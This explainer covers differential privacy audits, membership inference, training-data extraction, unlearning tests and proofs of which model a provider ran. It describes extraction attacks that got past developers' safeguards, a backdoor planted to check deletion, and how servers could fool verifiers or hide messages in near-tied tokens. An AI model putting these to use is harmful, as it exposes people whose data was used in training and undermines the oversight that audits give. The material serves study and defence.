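Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases, but many real systems use values up to 20. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists Apple features with ε between 2 and 16 per user per day. If a feature uses ε = 16 every day, simple addition gives a total of 480 after 30 days. In the membership table, even ε = 8 was too high to be of much use.

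The case for larger values of ε is that membership is unusually easy to guess, since an attacker may be right half the time by chance, while a long secret is much harder to guess. If a random nine-digit number appears in only one record, someone without access to that record has a one in a billion chance of guessing it. By the definition, the model can raise this chance to at most e^ε in a billion, plus δ. That limit is about 3 in a million with ε = 8, which is good protection, but almost 50% with ε = 20.

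McKenna and colleagues write that ε = 1,000 provides no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but they cite research in which even larger values of ε were effective against attempts to reconstruct training data. They also found that the noise at ε = 1,000 still affected training so much that the best ratio of tokens to weights was more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

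This suggests that DP-SGD often protects people better than a large ε implies, because the formula covers the worst possible data and attacker, and most real cases are milder. However, evidence for that extra protection has to come from testing attacks, and it has all the weaknesses of such evidence. A developer who reports ε = 8 has proved that long random secrets in single records are fairly safe, but hasn't proved much about whether an attacker can tell who was in the data.

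### How to state and judge a claim

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It keeps the draft's main tools, which are a pyramid of things to check and a list of common hazards. NIST says the revisions made the language more precise.

The draft's pyramid has ε and the protected unit at the top, the correctness of the algorithms and the security of the system in the middle, and access control, the threat model and how the organisation collects its data at the bottom. Each level depends on the ones below it. For example, if someone steals the original records, even a correct proof about the model no longer protects the people in them.

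A developer should report ε, δ and the protected unit together, because ε alone can mislead. Near and Darais give an example of a guarantee that can be written as either ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first looks much stronger, but both describe the same procedure. Values of ε are comparable only if δ and the unit are the same. Developers should also publish the original parameters so that others can do the conversion.

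By these standards, Google's claim for VaultGemma is well stated. It includes the unit, the treatment of repeated documents, the sampling method, the noise level and the accountant. Google also discloses that the model uses an existing Google vocabulary built without differential privacy, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the vocabulary might reveal.

The choice of δ is weaker. With 12.7 billion sequences, 1/n is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly below VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, the stated guarantee would allow a procedure that publishes one random sequence in full. McKenna and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose a δ of about this size. DP-SGD does not publish sequences, because it releases only noisy totals. But readers know this only from the description of the procedure, and they have to take Google's word that its engineers followed it.

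## Measuring leakage to check a privacy claim

A proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on leakage, but the limit holds only if the developer's code does what the proof assumes. In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks the trained model, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates a lower limit on leakage, which is the smallest ε compatible with the result. If this value is higher than the ε the developer claims, the claim is almost certainly false. If it is lower, the claim may be true, or the attack may have been too weak to expose a larger leak.

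### The canary game

Auditors usually work with a canary, a record that they insert into the training data to measure how much the model leaks about it. For the hospital's model, a canary might be an invented patient with a random nine-digit number. The basic audit is a guessing game:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether to include the canary, and train the model.
2. Calculate a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the canary's text.
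3. Guess "included" if the score is above a threshold and "left out" if it isn't.
4. Train new models in the same way, and count the right and wrong guesses.

This is membership inference, so differential privacy limits the true-positive rate (TPR) to at most e^ε × FPR + δ, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving this for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The auditor puts a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR into this formula, because the measured rates can be far from the real ones. Ten runs without a false positive, for example, would give a measured FPR of zero and an infinite ε, even though the real FPR could easily be 20%.

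These limits cap the ε that an audit can establish. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and every guess is right. With 95% confidence for each limit, the FPR could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.3%, and the TPR as low as 99.7%. If δ is negligible, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8. Even if the program published the canary in full every time, this audit could not show that ε is above 5.8. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives a cap of 5.6 for 1,000 trials, which matches a stricter confidence of 97.5% for each limit.

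To certify that ε is at least 8, the auditor would need nearly 9,000 runs of each kind with no wrong guesses. This is feasible for a small program that adds noise to a statistic, and early auditors ran such programs millions of times. But nobody can afford to repeat a training run like VaultGemma's thousands of times.

### Auditing in one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in one training run instead of many training runs. The auditor tosses a separate coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains one model, and ranks all the canaries by score. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and can skip the uncertain ones in between.

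If δ is negligible, nobody can guess one of these coin tosses correctly with a probability above e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4. However, all the guesses depend on the same model, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. Earlier auditors had attacked many canaries at once without proving that their bounds were valid.

Steinke and colleagues proved that, because the coin tosses are independent, a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than if each guess were independently right with the maximum probability, apart from a small term that depends on δ. For example, an auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. An auditor who gets 1,000 of 1,000 right reaches the same ceiling of 5.8 as before, with one training run instead of 2,000.

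In practice, the bounds were much lower than the proven values. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of 4 and could show only that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

Later methods extract more information from the same run. Mahloujifar and colleagues used the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives that the training procedure allows, instead of a single pair of ε and δ. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the scores directly instead of converting them into yes-or-no guesses. At each training step, they measured how far the noisy update points in a canary's direction, and they added up these measurements over the whole run. The total is only noise for canaries that were left out, and noise plus a shift for those that were included. Both sets of totals closely follow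 bell curves, so the auditor can estimate the curves and calculate ε from the difference between them.

Agrawal and colleagues tested all three methods on correct DP-SGD code and on code with deliberate errors. The claimed ε was 8 in every case, so a method catches an error only if its bound is above 8.

| Code | Actual ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
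|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the proof | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2023 method missed all three errors, including one that raised ε to 22. The 2026 method caught them all, but its bound is valid only if the totals follow bell curves and the ordinary training records don't push the updates in the canaries' directions. Agrawal and colleagues checked both assumptions in their experiments and found only tiny deviations.

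All these bounds come from white-box audits, in which the auditor sees every update and inserts artificial gradients that no real record would produce. Outside auditors usually see only the finished model. For this black-box setting, *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, 2025) improved the guesses by predicting how high each canary would score if the model had not trained on it. The average bounds for image classifiers were still only about 0.25 to 0.5. An audit this weak would contradict a claim of ε = 8 only if the program leaked a great deal.

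Liu and Xiong report that a black-box audit using one training run can match the results of thousands of runs if the auditor trains the model on data made for the audit. This tests the training code well, but it measures leakage about the artificial data rather than about the hospital's patients. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research up to January 2025 and found no audit of DP-SGD that needed only a few runs, left the program unmodified and came close to the proven ε.

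### What one run cannot reveal

Some leaks can't be detected in a single run, however good the attack. For example, a program might publish only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knows which of the other canaries were included can work out with certainty whether the last one was, so the program violates differential privacy for every finite ε. But an auditor who has to guess the status of all the canaries at once learns nothing useful about any single one. The original game, with one canary and repeated runs, would expose the leak almost immediately.

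*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies this kind of interference between canaries as the main obstacle to one-run audits. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) addresses it by designing canaries that are easy to detect but affect each other as little as possible.

One run can also miss rare failures. A program that publishes all its training data in 1% of runs, and nothing in the rest, has a 99% chance of passing.

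Such programs are extreme, and one run can be enough for many ordinary ones. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a bit that the auditor reads through a noisy channel, and uses information theory to work out when one run is enough. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report bounds close to the proven ε for standard methods of adding noise, including noise combined with random sampling. The auditor therefore needs to know something about how the program works before trusting a clean result from one run.

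### Errors in supposedly private code

Audits have exposed errors. The developers of an open-source training program claimed an ε of 0.21, but in 2022 Tramèr and several co-authors showed that the true value was at least 2.79.

An audit of the finished model can show that something is wrong but not where. To find where, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, test the program's individual steps. They run the program on a data set and record the output of every step that adds noise. Then they run it again with the same random numbers on a data set that differs in one record, and replace the outputs of the noisy steps with the recorded ones. From then on, any difference between the two runs outside those steps means that private data has leaked past the noise. Their tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ between the runs by more than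 the program's noise calculation allows.

In 12 open-source libraries, they found 13 violations, some of them very simple:

- SmartNoise limited the outliers in its data and then calculated a result from the original, unlimited data.
- Synthcity could calculate a noise level of zero for some settings, which switched off the protection.
- The MOSTLY AI engine sometimes ran two noisy calculations but counted only one, so the actual ε was twice the reported value.
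- Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records, which the proof treats as private.

The Opacus error matters mainly for small data sets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and it was still there during the audit. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX-Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. They stress that a clean result covers only the data sets and program paths they tried, so it doesn't prove the code is correct. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the flawed ones may contain more.

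Another common error is using a proof that doesn't match how the program selects its batches. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Many developers shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, which is faster, but report the ε for independent sampling. Independent sampling gives a record some extra protection because the record may not appear at all during a pass through the data, whereas with shuffling it appears exactly once.

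Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the effect by training many models. For a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1, they found that the actual value was at least 3.46 with batches of 100 records. With batches of 1,000, their lower bound was 0.96, which is consistent with the reported value. Some programs shuffle the data only partially, or form the batches first and then shuffle their order. When the reported ε was 0.1, the actual value was at least 0.29 with partial shuffling and at least 1.00 with batch shuffling.

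These violations mostly require small batches and an attacker with considerable access to the training process, so they may not put many people at risk. But differential privacy is supposed to hold against every attacker, so a developer who reports the wrong ε has not proved their privacy claim.

### Membership inference on ordinary language models

Most language models have no differential privacy guarantee, so there is no claimed ε to refute. A developer can still insert canaries and measure the leakage. Outsiders have to test the model on texts they believe were in the training data and texts they believe were not, because they can't insert canaries.

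Many early results from such comparisons were misleading. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are old Wikipedia articles and the non-members are articles about recent events. An attack can separate the two by their dates and topics, even if the model leaks nothing. In 2024, Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple programs could beat the best published attacks on several such test sets without using the model at all.

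Duan and colleagues avoided the problem in the same year by using models whose developers had published both the training data and a random sample of similar text held out of training. Existing attacks did barely better than guessing in most settings. One likely reason is that most texts appear only once or a few times among the hundreds of billions of tokens used to train these models, so a single text has little effect on the weights.

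In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) try to correct for the difference between the two groups, so that outsiders can audit a finished model without retraining it. They compare the canary game to a randomised medical trial and their own method to an observational study. They use each text's content alone to estimate the probability that it is a member. If a book's vocabulary already makes it 90% likely to be a member, correctly guessing that it is one is only weak evidence of leakage. One version of the method discounts each guess according to this probability, and another subtracts the overall effect of the difference between the groups.

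In their experiments, uncorrected audits could show leakage that wasn't there, while corrected audits gave valid bounds above zero for an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model. The method needs enough overlap between the two groups. If every member is from before 2020 and every non-member is from after 2023, the dates may explain every correct guess, so the audit can't establish anything. The result also depends on how well the auditor estimates the probabilities.

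The strongest attacks compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the text in question and some without it. Hayes and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with up to a billion weights, which took a lot of computing power. In realistic settings, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. For many texts, the attack's result changed with the randomness of training and was no more reliable than chance. An attacker would therefore struggle to show that one web page was in a large model's training data. Models that developers fine-tune repeatedly on a small set of records are usually much easier targets.

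### Extracting training text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. It is a more serious leak than membership inference because the attacker doesn't need to have the text already. It also happens with models that resist membership inference on average, since a model can memorise a few texts almost perfectly and retain little of the rest.

In 2023, a team led by Nasr and Carlini spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some of which contained personal details. Earlier attacks had suggested that ChatGPT revealed very little of its training text, but the new attack made it produce such text about 150 times as often as in normal use. OpenAI's training had made the chatbot less likely to output memorised text but had not removed that text from the weights.

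Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce books. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, they measured the share of the book that they could recover almost word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The figures show that a model's weights can store a text of tens of thousands of words, and that developers' safeguards don't reliably stop people from extracting it. They can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. They are also weak evidence about private records, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, whereas a patient's file may appear once.

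### Why a failed attack proves no privacy

An audit that gives ε ≥ 0.3 is compatible with an actual ε of 0.3, 8 or infinity. The bound depends on both the model and the attacker's skill, and a better attack can only raise it. The ChatGPT case is an example, since the model had passed the tests known at the time.

Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose a model fully exposes one record in 1,000 and reveals nothing about the rest. If half of the tested records are members, an attacker who guesses at random about the safe ones is right 50.05% of the time overall. That is barely better than chance, but if a hospital trained the model on the records of a million patients, 1,000 of them would be exposed. Auditors should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate and test the records most likely to stand out.

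Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined five defences whose developers had shown that attacks failed but had not proved that the defences protected privacy. Using stronger attacks on the most vulnerable records, they found that the original tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. DP-SGD did better than all five, even with an ε so large that its proof guaranteed almost no privacy.

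### Testing whether a model has unlearned a record

People sometimes ask a developer to delete their data after a model has trained on it. The developer can train a new model without the record, which is reliable but expensive, or adjust the existing weights, which is called machine unlearning. The aim is usually a model that nobody can distinguish from one trained without the record. This can be written as an inequality with ε and δ, like the definition of differential privacy, and a model trained with differential privacy at a small ε already comes close to meeting it.

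The most direct test compares the adjusted model with models retrained without the record. The TOFU benchmark makes this practical by using 200 invented authors. The tester fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about them, has it unlearn some of the authors, and compares it with a model that never learned about those authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

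A model can pass such a test after unlearning and still contain the information. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models running at full precision kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, and that ordinary compression to 4 bits per weight raised the figure to 83%. The unlearning methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. A tester should therefore also compress the model, fine-tune it briefly and attack it, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

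People outside the developer rarely have a retrained model for comparison. Sommer and colleagues proposed that users plant a harmless backdoor in their own data and check whether it still works after they ask the developer to delete the data. If it does, the developer has probably not deleted the data. If it doesn't, the developer may have deleted the data, or may only have removed or blocked the backdoor.

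Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights, so even complete access to the weights doesn't prove which data the developer used. They concluded that an auditor has to verify how the developer produced the model.

### The European test for an anonymous model

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers would benefit if a model trained on personal data counted as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on this question in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board concluded that such models are not always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case.

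Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract from it personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This is a threat model, and it depends on how the model is released. Anyone can attack published weights for as long as they like, whereas only a few employees may be able to query an internal model.

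The opinion lists tests that can serve as evidence, including membership inference, extraction and reconstruction of training data. It sets neither a maximum success rate nor the number of attempts a tester should make. Authorities can also examine how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used methods such as differential privacy, and whether the documentation supports the claim. The burden of proof is on the developer, and an authority that finds the evidence inadequate can conclude that the developer has failed its duty of accountability.

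A developer whose only evidence is failed attacks has a weak case under this test, because the law covers attacks that people are likely to use, including ones the developer didn't try. A differential privacy proof with a small ε is stronger evidence, but the opinion is about people, and many proofs, including VaultGemma's, protect only single records or passages.

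## Cryptographic and statistical proof of which model ran

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model gets back only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what the customer can't tell: which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it drew the tokens with the promised randomness. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) points out that providers have a reason to cheat, since smaller models cost less to run.

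Regulators have the same problem. If a developer submits one model for testing and serves another, the test results don't apply to the model people use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider serves customers a biased model and switches to an unbiased one during an audit.

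The methods in this section test whether an answer came from the agreed computation. They provide no evidence that the agreed model is safe. If the bank's assistant leaks an account balance, a valid proof shows only that the bank's approved model generated that answer.

### Freivalds' check

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a large matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Suppose a server claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed that the verifier pick a list r of random numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two are equal for every r.

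For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the verifier computes Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so it detects the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error.

A wrong C rarely passes the check if the random numbers come from a large range. If C is wrong, AB − C has a row with a nonzero entry. With the other numbers in r held constant, at most one value of the number that this entry multiplies makes the row's total zero. So if the verifier draws that number at random from m possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/m. This holds for any wrong C, provided that the server has to fix C before it learns r.

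For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, computing C the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. The check takes about 3 × 10^8 because it only multiplies a matrix by a list three times.

The check saves work only when B has many columns. When a server reads a prompt of 4,096 tokens, B has one column per token. When it writes an answer for one user, it processes one token at a time, so B has a single column. The check then multiplies the same weight matrix by another single column, which takes as much work as computing the product. But once the answer is finished, the verifier can check all its tokens together as one batch.

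Freivalds' check requires exact arithmetic and a verifier who has the weights, and it doesn't cover the nonlinear steps between the multiplications.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing anything else about secret inputs such as the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, identify three building blocks that recur in such proofs:

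- **Commitment.** The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the weights. It can't change the weights afterwards without changing the fingerprint, but it can prove facts about them.
- **Sumcheck.** The provider writes each layer as equations between whole numbers, calculated modulo a prime p. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and sumcheck verifies long sums.
- **Lookup.** Functions such as softmax are awkward to write as equations. The provider instead uses a fixed table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

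Sumcheck relies on a random test, as Freivalds' check does. Suppose f is a polynomial and the prover claims that f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1) = v. The prover sends the polynomial g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to show that f(r,0) + f(r,1) = g(r). This sum has half as many terms.

If v is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong g to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so the new claim is almost certainly also false. For a sum of 2^n terms, the two sides repeat this n times, until only one value of f is left to check against the commitments. In practice, the prover calculates the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so anyone can check the finished proof without taking part.

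An equation can hold modulo p but be false for ordinary whole numbers. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Solberg's prime is about two billion, and a cheat could exploit any total that exceeds it. Sable, Solberg's proof system, therefore also proves limits on the size of the numbers.

Lookups have a similar problem. Processing 16,384 tokens with a 32-billion-weight model takes about 700 billion lookups. If a cheat used a forbidden pair exactly p times, the count would wrap around to zero, so the pair would seem never to have occurred. Solberg prevents this by dividing the lookups into groups smaller than p.

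### The largest models with proofs

The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected with those for two systems from November 2026. The hardware, input lengths and exact claims differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 chip | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | – |
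| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | One CPU server | 1.4 | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 chip | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 chip | 44 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 chip | 110 | 19 MB | 17 s |

The Attestable figures come from a company's blog post, and the company hasn't published its code.

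FlashProve is a research prototype from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its usual rate.

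Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. They also aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

The two systems also prove different claims. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token, the highest-scoring one after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser rule. Neither setting checks random draws, so a server could generate many answers with the right model and send the one it prefers. The server could also cut a reply short, and the proof would still pass. Sable covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random draws, whose seed depends on a number from the customer. This comparison is Solberg's, but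 Ticong also reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request.

For the claim that a given model ran, the trusted computing base (TCB) contains the program that checks the proof and the cryptographic assumptions. It doesn't contain the server's hardware or the program that writes the proof, because a bug in either can't make a false claim pass. Such a bug could still leak the weights. Infobae reports that even the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about them.

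FlashProve includes a fast checking program in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The team proved in Lean that the Lean program accepts only claims covered by the security theorem. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the C++ code match exactly.

A provider could also commit to the wrong weights from the start, so the auditors who test a model need to compute its fingerprint themselves or see a proof that the model they tested matches the fingerprint.

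### Why identical requests give different numbers

The rounding errors that can mislead verifiers also make inference hard to repeat, because a floating-point total depends on the order of the additions. On a server, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server handles together. The resulting tiny differences can change which token the server picks when two have almost the same score, and every later token is then computed from different text.

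In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model that always picked the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the main operations so that the order of additions for one request no longer depended on the other requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. The method makes answers repeatable on one kind of server, but a different chip or a new software version may still add the numbers in a different order.

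Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by replacing the model with an integer-only version, which is somewhat less accurate. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. A common 8-bit floating-point version raised perplexity by only 0.7%. On tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

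A provider has to serve the integer version to every customer who might want a proof. Ticong reports that Anthropic found that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is expected given Solberg's report that FlashProve's top token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than 0.1% of the time.

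Speed is less of an obstacle. Solberg's integer version generated text slightly faster than the 8-bit floating-point version for a single user but at 79% of its speed for 32 users at once.

Verifiers checking ordinary floating-point inference have to accept small numerical differences, which a dishonest server operator can exploit. When two tokens are nearly tied, the operator can choose either one and attribute the choice to rounding. By making many such choices, the operator could even hide a message in an answer that passes the check.

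### Committing to a trace and opening random parts

A server can avoid most of the work of a full proof if the verifier checks only a random part of the computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the server commits to the weights in advance and to every activation when it answers. The verifier then picks a random unit in the output layer. The server reveals that unit's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, and the verifier recalculates the unit. The verifier then picks one of the units that fed into it, and they repeat the check, and so on back to the input.

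Checking a whole path works better than checking one random unit, because two similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. The server's extra work takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes.

Anchuri and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 11 million weights and on Llama-2-7B. When a different model produced the activations, every path they tried revealed the difference. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the right weights but lead to a wrong output, and none succeeded in millions of paths. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

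One such attack follows from a limit they describe. If a layer has N units and the server falsifies only one, a random path detects it with a probability of at most 1/N. A server could run the right language model but raise a single token's score in the output layer so that the model writes that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at that score, and even 100 paths would find it only about 0.1% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that security against such a server remains an open problem. Their method also reveals some of the weights.

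*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layers that matter most to the output instead of choosing at random. For LLaMA2, the method adds 0.97% to the server's running time. Its chance of missing a wrong output depends on which parts the verifier asks to see.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving cryptographic proofs for a random sample of layers. It covers models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, though the result for the largest comes from a single run. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so if the server falsifies one layer and has to prove eight, it gets caught 10% of the time. The random choice has to come from outside the server, because a server that derives it by hashing its own commitment can make trivial changes and hash again until the false layer isn't in the sample.

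These odds may be good enough against a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model. Even a small chance of exposure per answer adds up over many answers, and a large fine could make the fraud unprofitable. But these odds offer little protection to someone who depends on one particular answer.

### Re-running a sample of requests

An auditor with the weights can repeat some of the requests. If the auditor repeats a random 1%, a server that substitutes another model 300 times has a 95% chance of being caught, and one that does so once has a 1% chance. The server must not know in advance which requests the auditor will repeat, and it must keep a record it can't change later.

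Rerunning a model on a finished answer takes less time than generating the answer, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together. Comparing the model's internal numbers, called activations, is also more informative than comparing the text. In *TOPLOC*, the server stores a summary of its activations that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the auditor checks whether a new run gives nearly the same numbers. In the developers' tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even across different types of GPU. MATS, a research training programme, reports that a similar method, Activation-DiFR, distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after two output tokens.

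Such tests compare a server with particular alternatives. Their tolerance for rounding differences also allows small deliberate changes. A server can also produce a valid summary with the right model but send the customer a different text, unless the comparison includes the customer's copy.

If two providers run the same model and at least one is honest, a verifier can settle disagreements with very little work. Each provider commits to its sequence of intermediate results. The verifier asks both for the result in the middle, continues with the half containing the first disagreement, and repeats this until only one step is left, which it recalculates. A trillion steps take about 40 rounds. The method doesn't work if the providers collude, because they can agree on any answer. It also requires repeatable arithmetic, because the honest provider has to reproduce the agreed result exactly.

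Re-execution also helps when the parties don't trust each other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates the fast hardware that repeats the computation from a minimal trusted computing base (TCB) that handles the security-critical steps. The next section covers another approach, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it runs.

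### Testing the outputs alone

A customer can still test the answers statistically without the provider's cooperation. Suppose the advertised model starts its reply to a prompt with "tea" 30% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. If the customer knows the 30% figure from running the open weights, about 170 replies are enough to detect the cheaper model four times out of five, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

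In practice, tests compare whole answers to many prompts. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those produced by the original weights. The test can't distinguish fraud from a software bug or an undisclosed but harmless setting.

A dishonest provider can defeat such tests. If it substitutes the cheaper model for only one request in ten, the 10-point difference shrinks to one point, and the customer needs about 100 times as many replies to detect it. The provider can also recognise test prompts and send them to the right model, or compress the weights so lightly that the answers hardly change. If the model is closed, outsiders can't run the weights to get reference answers. They can detect that a service has changed since last month, but they can't tell whether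 it ever ran the advertised model.

### Proofs about training

A proof about inference connects an answer to particular weights but doesn't show where those weights came from. Thudi and colleagues showed that different data can lead to the same weights, so a claim about training data requires evidence about the training run.

The developer can save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and random numbers used in each stretch of training. An auditor then repeats some stretches and compares the results. A developer who adds secret data in only one stretch will probably escape detection. Rounding differences are a bigger problem in training than in inference because they accumulate over many steps, and an auditor who tolerates them may also miss small manipulations. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solves this by calculating with extra precision,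 rounding the intermediate results, and sharing the rounding decisions that could go either way. With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced exactly the same weights, but the largest model tested was a GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

Cryptographic proofs of training exist mainly for fine-tuning. VeriLoRA proves individual steps of a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. According to figures collected by Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as running it. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. That may be acceptable for a hospital's fine-tuned model, but a thousandfold increase in the cost of training a large model from scratch is not.

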